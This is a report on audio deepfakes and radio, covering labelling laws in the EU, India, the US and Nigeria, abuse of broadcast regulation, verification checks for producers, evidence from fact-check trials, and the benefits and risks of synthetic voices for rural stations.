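**The European Union** has the broadest rules. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that fact. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) count a podcast that clones its regular presenters' voices as a deepfake even if nobody intends to deceive, but not audio that a station has only cleaned of noise or evened out in volume. Under the guidelines, users of AI should also consider who is likely to hear the audio, including people who know little about AI and may be easier to mislead.

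Listeners must be able to notice the label without any special tool, so a watermark is not enough. A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, explains how to comply. For audio, the code requires a spoken disclaimer in plain language, with reminders in longer programmes, according to eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*.

How often a station repeats the label matters on radio because people tune in at any time. Suppose a station announces every 20 minutes that its presenter is synthetic, as Couleur 3 did in Switzerland. Someone who listens for 10 minutes has about a 50% chance of hearing the announcement. If a listener records 30 seconds and shares it as a voice note, the clip has about a 2.5% chance of including the label. Under the guidelines, the station isn't expected to plan for everyone who might receive the clip later.

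The AI Act's labelling rule for deepfakes may not cover invented callers. The Act defines a deepfake partly by its resemblance to existing persons, objects, places, entities or events. A voice that imitates no real person does not clearly meet that test, although a fake phone-in might count as imitating a real event. Until regulators or courts settle this, a station could argue that its synthetic callers need no label.

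Makers of speech systems must also put machine-readable marks in the audio. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that companies signing the code must offer detection tools free to media organisations and fact-checkers. If companies open these tools to newsrooms in Ghana or Nigeria, the European rules could help there too, though only with audio from companies that comply. Companies that breach the rules can be fined up to 3% of their turnover, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026). In December 2026 the duties were only four months old, too recent to judge how regulators will enforce them.

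India changed its rules for online platforms on 20 February 2026. Platforms must ensure that lawful AI-generated audio begins with a disclosure and, where technically feasible, must attach permanent data about its origin, according to Mondaq's *India's 2026 IT Rules on Synthetic Media*. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) describes a three-hour limit for removing illegal material.

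The Indian rules fit social media better than speech passed between phones, because a messaging company cannot check encrypted voice notes for labels. The rules also do not apply to radio stations, but India has long controlled radio news more crudely, by barring private FM stations from producing their own bulletins. They may only relay the state broadcaster's. This makes it hard for a private station to spread forged news, but it leaves listeners dependent on the government for radio news.

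**The United States** has acted mainly on phone calls. A 1991 law restricts automated calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". On 8 February 2024, a few weeks after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial, so callers generally need a person's consent before using one in a call to their mobile phone. The rule applies to honest messages as well as forged ones, so officials need not prove that anyone was deceived.

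The ruling came after the Biden calls, so the FCC fined Steve Kramer for displaying a false caller number, which was already illegal. In June 2025 the Supreme Court decided, in a case about unwanted faxes, that trial judges need not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law. A judge in a private lawsuit could therefore disagree with the FCC about AI voices.

American broadcasting rules are weaker than the rules on calls. The FCC forbids hoaxes about crimes and catastrophes only if the station knows the story is false, can foresee that airing it will cause substantial harm, and does cause that harm. A producer fooled by a cloned voice does not break that rule. Stations also may not censor a candidate's own advertisements, so they could have to air one that clones an opponent's voice. In 2024 the FCC proposed requiring on-air disclosure of AI in political advertisements, but Brendan Carr, who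 became its chairman in January 2025, had opposed the plan.

**Nigeria** relies on general rules. The National Broadcasting Commission (NBC) holds stations to a code on accuracy and incitement, but it has lost its power to fine them, at least for now. The Federal High Court held in 2023 that the commission is not a court and cannot punish stations as one. Agbo (2026), in *NBC seeks approval to refile appeal against ruling*, reports that in August the commission asked for more time to challenge a ruling against its fines, after judges struck out its first appeal as defective.

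Without fines, the NBC has to choose between mild sanctions, such as a warning, and severe ones, such as suspension. This is a poor position for a regulator a few weeks before an election. On 2 December 2026 the information minister, Mohammed Idris, urged media organisations to set their own standards on AI to prevent the spread of deepfakes (Mohammed, 2026, *Minister urges Nigerian media organisations to establish clear standards for AI use*). Police can still act against forgers under criminal law, as they did when they arrested a suspect over the false Tinubu recordings.

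Labelling laws mainly affect people who are willing to obey them. Such a law would have required the Sydney station CADA to tell listeners that its presenter was synthetic, but someone who forges a general's order to attack will not label it. If listeners come to expect labels, an unlabelled forgery may seem more credible. Laws on fraud, incitement and impersonation matter more for forgeries.

### Closing stations to silence critics

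The strongest argument against giving regulators more power is how some governments already use the power they have. In April 2024 Burkina Faso's regulator suspended the BBC and Voice of America for two weeks after they reported on a Human Rights Watch investigation that accused soldiers of killing at least 223 civilians. In December 2024 Niger's military government suspended the BBC for three months over its coverage of a jihadist attack on the army. Guinea's authorities withdrew the licences of six private radio and television stations in May 2024, saying they had not met their licence conditions.

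The Centre for Human Rights, University of Pretoria (2026), says in its World Radio Day statement that governments use emergency and national security laws to justify bans, heavy fines and the loss of licences, often without due process. Some have jammed stations during elections. Governments can therefore jam a critic as easily as a station that incites killing, as Radio Free Asia's director feared.

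Pauli cites dozens of incidents in which African leaders used the tribunal's RTLM convictions to defend restrictions on political opponents. A law against deepfakes could also be abused, because a minister could call a genuine leaked recording fake and use the law to threaten the station that aired it.

Public opinion does not always restrain governments. Afrobarometer's *World Press Freedom Day* (2026) reports that 65% of people in 38 African countries support media freedom, but only 27% do in Mali, where most favour government control of what the media publish. Between the 2019–2021 and 2024–2025 surveys, the share of people who think their media are free fell by 34 percentage points in Guinea and 22 in Nigeria.

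Closing a station does the most harm where people have no other source of news. Some listeners will probably turn to word of mouth and voice notes, where false recordings already circulate and no regulator monitors them. A government that closes a trusted station before an election may therefore increase the risk it claims to be reducing.

Strict rules also burden small stations more than large ones. Suppose each station must spend $1,000 a year on detection software, archives and paperwork. That is 0.5% of a commercial station's $200,000 annual budget, but 20% of a community station's $5,000 budget. The Pretoria centre notes that many community stations already struggle for money and frequencies under rules that favour commercial broadcasters. If community stations close, their audiences may move to stations that politicians own.

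Regulators can fairly reply that somebody has to be able to act faster than a court. A station that names people for a mob to attack can do its damage in hours, whereas the tribunal took more than nine years to convict RTLM's founders. Nigeria's regulator, the NBC, also said on 4 December 2026 that national cohesion should not come at the expense of freedom of expression, as Ogundapo (2026) reports in *NBC cautions against silencing criticism in public discourse*. But in April 2025 it had told stations not to play "Tell Your Papa", a song by the rapper Eedris Abdulkareem that criticised President Tinubu.

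The NBC's powers can also protect a station. In August 2025 the governor of Nigeria's Niger State ordered the closure of Badeggi FM, a private station that he accused of inciting violence. The federal information minister responded that only the NBC could order a closure. If no single body were responsible for licences, local politicians could more easily close stations they disliked.

### Making the powers harder to abuse

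Whether a regulator can resist pressure depends largely on who appoints its members and who funds it. Under the law that created the NBC, the commission considers applications and recommends them through the information minister to the president, who grants the licence. An opposition politician who wants a station therefore needs a rival's approval. Fixed terms, appointments shared among several institutions and income from licence fees would all make such a regulator less dependent on the government in power.

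In Ghana, the National Communications Authority manages frequencies, while the National Media Commission, which the constitution protects from government control, handles media standards. Regulations in 2015 required broadcasters to get their content approved in advance, but the Supreme Court struck down the requirement in 2016.

Despite the division, stations can still be closed on technical grounds. In June 2025 the frequency authority ordered 64 radio stations off the air over faults such as expired authorisations. President Mahama then asked for them to be put back on air and gave the owners 30 days to put their papers in order. When so many stations are in breach, a regulator can easily single out its critics without mentioning anything they said. Publishing a list of breaches and giving every station the same deadline would make that harder.

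Courts can limit the damage if they act fast. On 25 June 2025 Kenya's Communications Authority ordered stations to stop live coverage of anti-government protests, and officials cut several broadcasters off the air. The High Court suspended the order within about a day. A decision months later would have been of little use to people trying to follow the protests as they happened.

A regulator could keep the power to suspend a station immediately, but only for broadcasts that call for violence against people. The order should expire after perhaps 72 hours unless a judge approves it, so that a government can't prolong the suspension by delaying the hearing. For a forged recording, ordering the station to broadcast a correction is usually better than closing it, because the correction reaches the same audience at the same time of day. If the station checked the recording with the person it imitates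 and corrected the error quickly, the regulator could waive the penalty.

Penalties also work better when breaches are easy to discover. If a party secretly pays a station $2,000 to air generated propaganda and the regulator catches one such case in ten, the fine has to exceed $20,000 before the station can expect to lose money on the deal. A fine that large would close most community stations. If the regulator caught half of the cases, a fine of just over $4,000 would be enough. Requiring stations to keep recordings for three months and to name whoever paid for each programme would help regulators catch more cases, and it would cost much less than detection software. The recordings would also let a station prove in court what it had broadcast.

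## What can local stations and their listeners do?

A producer can stop a forged recording before it airs, while a regulator can usually act only afterward. The best checks for a producer on a deadline need little more than a phone and a good list of numbers.

### Twenty minutes before a call-in programme

Suppose a regular listener forwards a voice note to a station's WhatsApp number at 5.40 pm, 20 minutes before the call-in programme, and wants the station to play it on air. The speaker sounds like the district commissioner. He warns that men from the next valley will attack tonight and tells every household to arm itself.

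The producer should first decide that the clip will not air at six unless somebody confirms it, and then phone the commissioner on a number the station already has, because the number that sent the note, or one mentioned in it, may belong to the forger. Calling out also guards against a forger who imitates the commissioner live on an incoming call.

The producer should then call people in the next valley, such as a nurse or a shopkeeper, and ask what they can see. This tests the claim instead of the voice, so it works equally well against a clone, a spliced recording and an honest mistake. Tracing the note to its first sender takes longer. WhatsApp marks messages as forwarded but doesn't show who recorded them, so the producer has to ask each sender in turn. The times in the table are rough estimates.

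| Check | Time | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the clip | None | A true warning goes out late | Someone with power over the station insists on airing it |
| Phone the supposed speaker on a known number | 5 minutes | A little phone credit | The phone is off, or the speaker has a reason to lie |
| Phone people at the scene | 10–15 minutes | A little phone credit | The station knows nobody there, or they have only heard the same rumour |
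| Trace the first sender | An hour to several days | Staff time | The trail ends in a large group, or someone is afraid to answer |
| Compare with older recordings | Half an hour to a week | Staff time and a stored archive | The clip is short or noisy, or the speaker is little known |
| Ask outside experts | Usually days | Staff time | The programme is live |

Only the first three checks fit into 20 minutes. Outside help is slow and scarce. Dubawa reports that claims of audio deepfakes overwhelmed fact-checkers during Nigeria's 2023 elections. According to GIJN, the pilot of the WITNESS expert group had about 40 specialists and examined dozens of clips. That is useful for a national scandal, but not for a village station every evening. Detection software is fast, but it works poorly on voice notes that have passed through several phones.

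Phoning the supposed speaker works best for announcements. A commissioner who wants people to do something will gladly confirm the message, so if his office knows nothing about it, it is almost certainly false. Phoning works badly for leaks, because a politician caught promising something illegal has a strong reason to say a genuine recording is fake. But leaks are rarely urgent, so the station can hold one for days while it looks for a second recording of the same event. A second recording provided the best evidence in the dispute over Matthew Opoku Prempeh's speech in Ghana.

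Holding a clip also does harm if its warning is true. Suppose one urgent clip in ten is false, and airing a false one does 20 times as much harm as airing a true one an hour late. If airing a true clip late does one unit of harm, then playing ten clips immediately does 20 units, and holding them all for an hour to check them does nine. Flood warnings are different, because a late one can kill people, while a false one may only make them move their animals for a night. A presenter could reasonably pass on a flood warning as unconfirmed while a colleague checks it, but a clip that accuses or threatens a group of people should wait until it has been checked.

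Callers can also play a recording down the phone during the programme. A station can reduce this risk by taking each caller's number and ringing back before putting the person on air. If it logs the numbers, it can also spot supposedly different callers using the same one, though someone with several SIM cards could get round this. Ringing back uses phone credit, which may be a serious expense for a community station.

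These checks don't help much if an official or an armed group comes to the studio and orders the staff to play the clip. Staff can agree in advance who may switch off the transmitter, and if the station has a partner elsewhere, they can ask that partner to broadcast a denial. Both actions are dangerous for the people who take them, and a producer who gives in under threat has not failed at verification.

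### Arrangements to make before an emergency

A producer can confirm a message in five minutes only if the right person answers. Stations can prepare by agreeing with officials, police, clinics, clergy and chiefs on who will confirm urgent messages, with at least two contacts for each kind of news. Stations and their contacts should exchange numbers in person and make a test call about once a month. They could also agree on a question that a stranger could not answer, in case a contact has to call from an unfamiliar phone.

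Chiefs and clergy belong on the list because many listeners trust them. Glennerster and colleagues cite a 2017 Afrobarometer survey in which 69% of rural people in Burkina Faso had a great deal of confidence in traditional leaders. If the rumour concerns a conflict between two communities, the station needs contacts in both, since a chief or a police commander may be taking sides. The arrangement should cover only urgent public messages. If a station sought approval for every story, an official could block criticism by not answering the phone.

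Aid groups have run similar networks for ordinary rumours. During the West African Ebola epidemic, the media charity Internews ran a service in Liberia called DeySay. Health workers and volunteers sent in rumours by text message, and staff in the capital sent local media a regular newsletter about the rumours and the facts. In Kenya's Tana Delta, where farmers and herders had fought deadly clashes, residents reported rumours to a service called Una Hakika, which checked them with local contacts and sent back what it found. Both services predate convincing voice clones, but checking a claim with people nearby does not depend on how a recording was made.

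A station that airs a forgery should correct it quickly, in the same programme and language, and repeat the correction because audiences change through the day. If each correction reached 40% of the people who heard the forgery, three would reach about 78% of them, assuming that hearing one did not affect the chance of hearing another. Presenters should describe the fake without replaying it, or someone who tunes in halfway through may take it as genuine. Correcting it on air also makes the correction common knowledge, since listeners know that others heard it too.

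### Do fact-checks help listeners?

The longest trial of fact-checks sent by phone took place in South Africa. Jeremy Bowles, Horacio Larreguy and three colleagues worked with Africa Check, a fact-checking organisation, which sent participants three fact-checks on WhatsApp every two weeks for six months. One group got a one-sentence text message about each claim, with a link to an article. Others got a lively podcast with two hosts, in one of three versions: 4 to 6 minutes long, 6 to 8 minutes long, or 6 to 8 minutes long with added sympathy for people frightened by false stories. A comparison group got no fact-checks.

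Fact-checks slightly improved participants' ability to tell true stories from false ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group past about 2% of the others. Scepticism about well-known conspiracy theories rose by 0.11 standard deviations. The tests used stories that Africa Check had not covered, so what participants learned applied beyond the fact-checked stories. They became more doubtful of false stories but not clearly more doubtful of true ones, and their trust in radio and television news did not fall significantly.

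The researchers found no increase in how often people tried to verify what they heard, and no change in where they got their news. The improvement also depended on payment, which a station cannot offer its listeners. Most participants who got fact-checks could earn money by answering quiz questions about them. Those whose quizzes were about popular culture instead learned little.

According to EGAP's *Mercury Project Spotlight*, an interview with the researchers, the short texts and the sympathetic podcast did the most to reduce belief in false stories and willingness to share them. The texts were much shorter than any of the podcasts, so the trial can't separate the effect of reading from the effect of brevity, which matters for audiences who cannot read. A one-sentence voice note would have separated the two, and it would be the version most like a radio announcement. The participants were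 a poor match for radio's least-schooled listeners, because the researchers recruited them through Facebook and 89% had secondary education. The final survey came at the end of the six months, and Bowles (2022), in *Does the effect of repeated exposure to fact-checks to combat misinformation vary*, registered a follow-up to measure effects about nine months later.

In *Debunking highly prevalent health misinformation using audio dramas delivered by WhatsApp*, Winters, Oppenheim and colleagues (2021) asked whether a correction should mention the false claim. They recruited 736 adults in Freetown, Sierra Leone, where about half believed that mosquitoes cause typhoid. One group received four short dramas in Krio, the country's common language. These dramas stated the false belief, explained why it was wrong and gave the real cause, contaminated food and water. A second group received dramas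 with only the correct facts, and a third heard about breastfeeding.

Naming the falsehood worked better. If half of the breastfeeding group still believed the mosquito story at the end, the trial's unadjusted results imply that about 24% of the typhoid group that heard the falsehood named still believed it, compared with 33% of the other typhoid group. The gap between the two typhoid groups was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for traits such as education and age. Both typhoid groups also reported drinking treated water more often to prevent typhoid.

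In the Freetown trial, people who had the facts right at the start were less likely to believe the mosquito story later if their drama had refuted it. This is evidence against some health workers' worry that repeating a false claim will spread it. But 94% of participants had already heard that typhoid and malaria go together, so the result may not apply to rumours that few people know. A station that has aired a forgery should tell listeners it was fake, because they have already heard it. If a clip has reached only a few phones, announcing it to a whole district may do more harm than good.

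The Freetown participants also had more schooling than most radio audiences, since only 11% had a primary education or less. The team gave them about a dollar of phone data for each drama, but 30% still heard none of the episodes.

The best evidence from people who read little comes from the Burkina Faso radio campaign, in a region where only 20% of rural adults had any formal education. The campaign reduced false beliefs about contraception but used far more airtime than an occasional correction. Campaign stations broadcast 195 hours of family planning content a year, compared with 31 hours on other stations. An earlier version of the paper, Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen's *Media, social pressure, and combating misinformation* (2023), explains that the ordinary programmes mostly told people where to get contraception and when it was free, which many already knew. The campaign's makers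 first asked people what they feared, then addressed those fears.

The campaign had its largest effect on women who already used contraception or wanted no more children, not on those who knew least. A correction may therefore mainly help people who were already leaning towards the truth.

The pilot cost $42.50 a year for each additional woman using contraception. For about 37,000 such women, that is roughly $1.6 million a year, or nearly $200,000 per station. No community station could pay for this alone. When the campaign went national, the cost fell to about $7 per woman, probably because many stations could share the same recordings. Networks of stations could share fact-checks in the same way.

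Other projects are more useful as examples of formats than as proof that they work. *Cost-effectiveness evaluation of a radio campaign to improve full vaccination coverage* describes an Ethiopian programme with a 10-minute drama, 10 minutes with a health worker and a 30-minute phone-in. The study compared one district that received the programme with one that did not, so other differences between the districts could have affected the result. In Nepal, stations answered vaccine rumours through a song programme, and the Asian Development Bank (ADB) quotes a listener who says it changed her mind.

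### Why people trust Radio Ndeke Luka

Corrections work only if people believe the station that makes them. Radio Ndeke Luka broadcasts in the Central African Republic, a country with a long civil conflict and active Russian disinformation campaigns. In the areas it covers, 90% of people name it as the station they trust most, and fewer than 3% name the state, UN-backed or Russian-backed stations. Foreign donors fund Radio Ndeke Luka, but that does not seem to have hurt people's trust in it.

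*Why trust the media?* (Botzenhardt, Cardinaux and colleagues, 2025) used surveys from 2022 and 2024 in and around ten towns to find out who named the station. People who found its news clear, objective and balanced were more likely to name it, as were those who usually listened to the radio with other people. Frequent users of television and social media, city dwellers and people with more education were less likely to.

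Surprisingly, people were no more likely to trust the station if they could hear it in the language they used most, or if they said it helped them check whether information was true. Language may have made no difference because most people understand French or Sango, the station's two languages. The estimate for fact-checking was slightly negative, but too imprecise to mean much.

These are correlations, and for the most important ones the cause could run in either direction, since someone who trusts a station will probably also call its news balanced. Because 90% of people gave the same answer, there is also little variation to explain. Fondation Hirondelle, the Swiss organisation that founded the station, ran the surveys and commissioned the analysis, and people may have been polite to its interviewers. The researchers also found no clear sign that the station's coverage reduced violence.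 They have drafted a better test, in which listeners would hear either a specific or a vague report without knowing who made it, then say how much they trusted the source.

The findings tentatively suggest that, for a small station, clear and even-handed news matters more for trust than a fact-checking slot. Forgers also have more reason to imitate a trusted station. Someone could circulate a fake Radio Ndeke Luka bulletin as a voice note, and many people might believe it. The station broadcasts on 100.9 MHz from all 13 of its transmitters. If it told listeners that it always repeats urgent news there on the hour, anyone with a radio could check a suspicious bulletin without reading or using the internet.

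### Published advice on AI

Farm Radio International, a Canadian charity that supports African broadcasters, gives the most detailed advice for small stations. It says that before airing anything made with AI, staff should check the facts independently, look for bias, tell the audience that AI was used, and name a human editor who is responsible for the result. It recommends against cloning a voice without the person's written consent and an agreement on payment. It also says stations should disclose when a voice is AI-generated or when AI did much of the work on a script.

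This is sensible advice for a station's own use of AI, but it is less useful against forgeries from outside. The guide's tips for spotting AI content mostly cover writing style, blurred edges in images and data attached to files, so they would do little to help a producer check a suspicious voice note.

UNESCO, the UN's culture and education agency, made AI the theme of World Radio Day in February 2026, with the slogan "AI is a tool, not a voice". It offered stations training and tools to try out, with an emphasis on small stations, according to RedTech (2026), a trade magazine that was also UNESCO's coordinator for the day. RedTech reports that broadcasters had registered nearly 750 events and other activities by mid-January, but this count does not show that any station changed how it works.

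Neither set of advice comes with trial evidence that stations following it air fewer forgeries. The disclosure rule most needs a trial. In Lavan and colleagues' test, people trusted generic synthetic voices slightly more than real ones. A label might remove that advantage, so stations that fear losing it have a motive to leave the label out. Wording probably matters too, since "AI-generated" may mean nothing to someone who has never used a chatbot. "A computer made this voice, and our editor checked the words" would be easier to understand.

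Journalists' training in AI tools also lags behind their use. Farm Radio International cites a 2023 survey in Zambia in which 60% of journalists used AI tools, and 73% of those users had no formal training.

### What a ban on synthetic voices would give up

Some of the claimed benefits of AI on rural radio do not depend on synthetic voices. *World Radio Day 2026* (2026), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes how weather agencies increasingly use machine learning to improve rainfall forecasts in the Sahel, and how community stations turn the forecasts into advice on when to sow or prepare for floods. In Somalia, stations tell herders to move their animals before pasture fails. A person can read all this advice on air, so a ban on synthetic voices would not affect it.

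Synthetic speech could help most with translating and recording the messages. *Project design and technology trade-offs* describes how a UN team in Sierra Leone wrote health messages in English and Krio in 2020, which a consultant and local experts then recorded and repeatedly revised. Each recording lasted a minute at most. Software could produce new versions in seconds, but someone would still have to check them.

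Checking machine-translated bulletins is hard to avoid. If each sentence had an independent 13% chance of a translation error, the rate DeRenzi and colleagues found for Chichewa, a 20-sentence bulletin would have about a 94% chance of containing at least one. An error in a pesticide dose could poison somebody. Even with a newer model, a station would need a fluent speaker to review each bulletin. That person could read it aloud in 90 seconds, so using a synthetic voice would save almost no time on a single bulletin.

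Synthetic speech saves much more time when there are many versions to record. A weather service with forecasts for 40 districts in three languages would need 120 bulletins a day, or three hours of reading at 90 seconds each. If the bulletins follow a fixed pattern, a speaker of each language can approve the standard sentences once and then check only the place names and numbers. Synthetic voices could also answer phone lines at any hour, so a farmer who missed the morning programme could still hear the forecast.

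Such services need a clear, generic voice and gain little from cloning a real person's. A station could keep one recognisable synthetic voice for automated bulletins and never clone its presenters, even with their consent. Listeners would then know which voice is computer-generated, and a familiar presenter's voice would still mean that the presenter had spoken.
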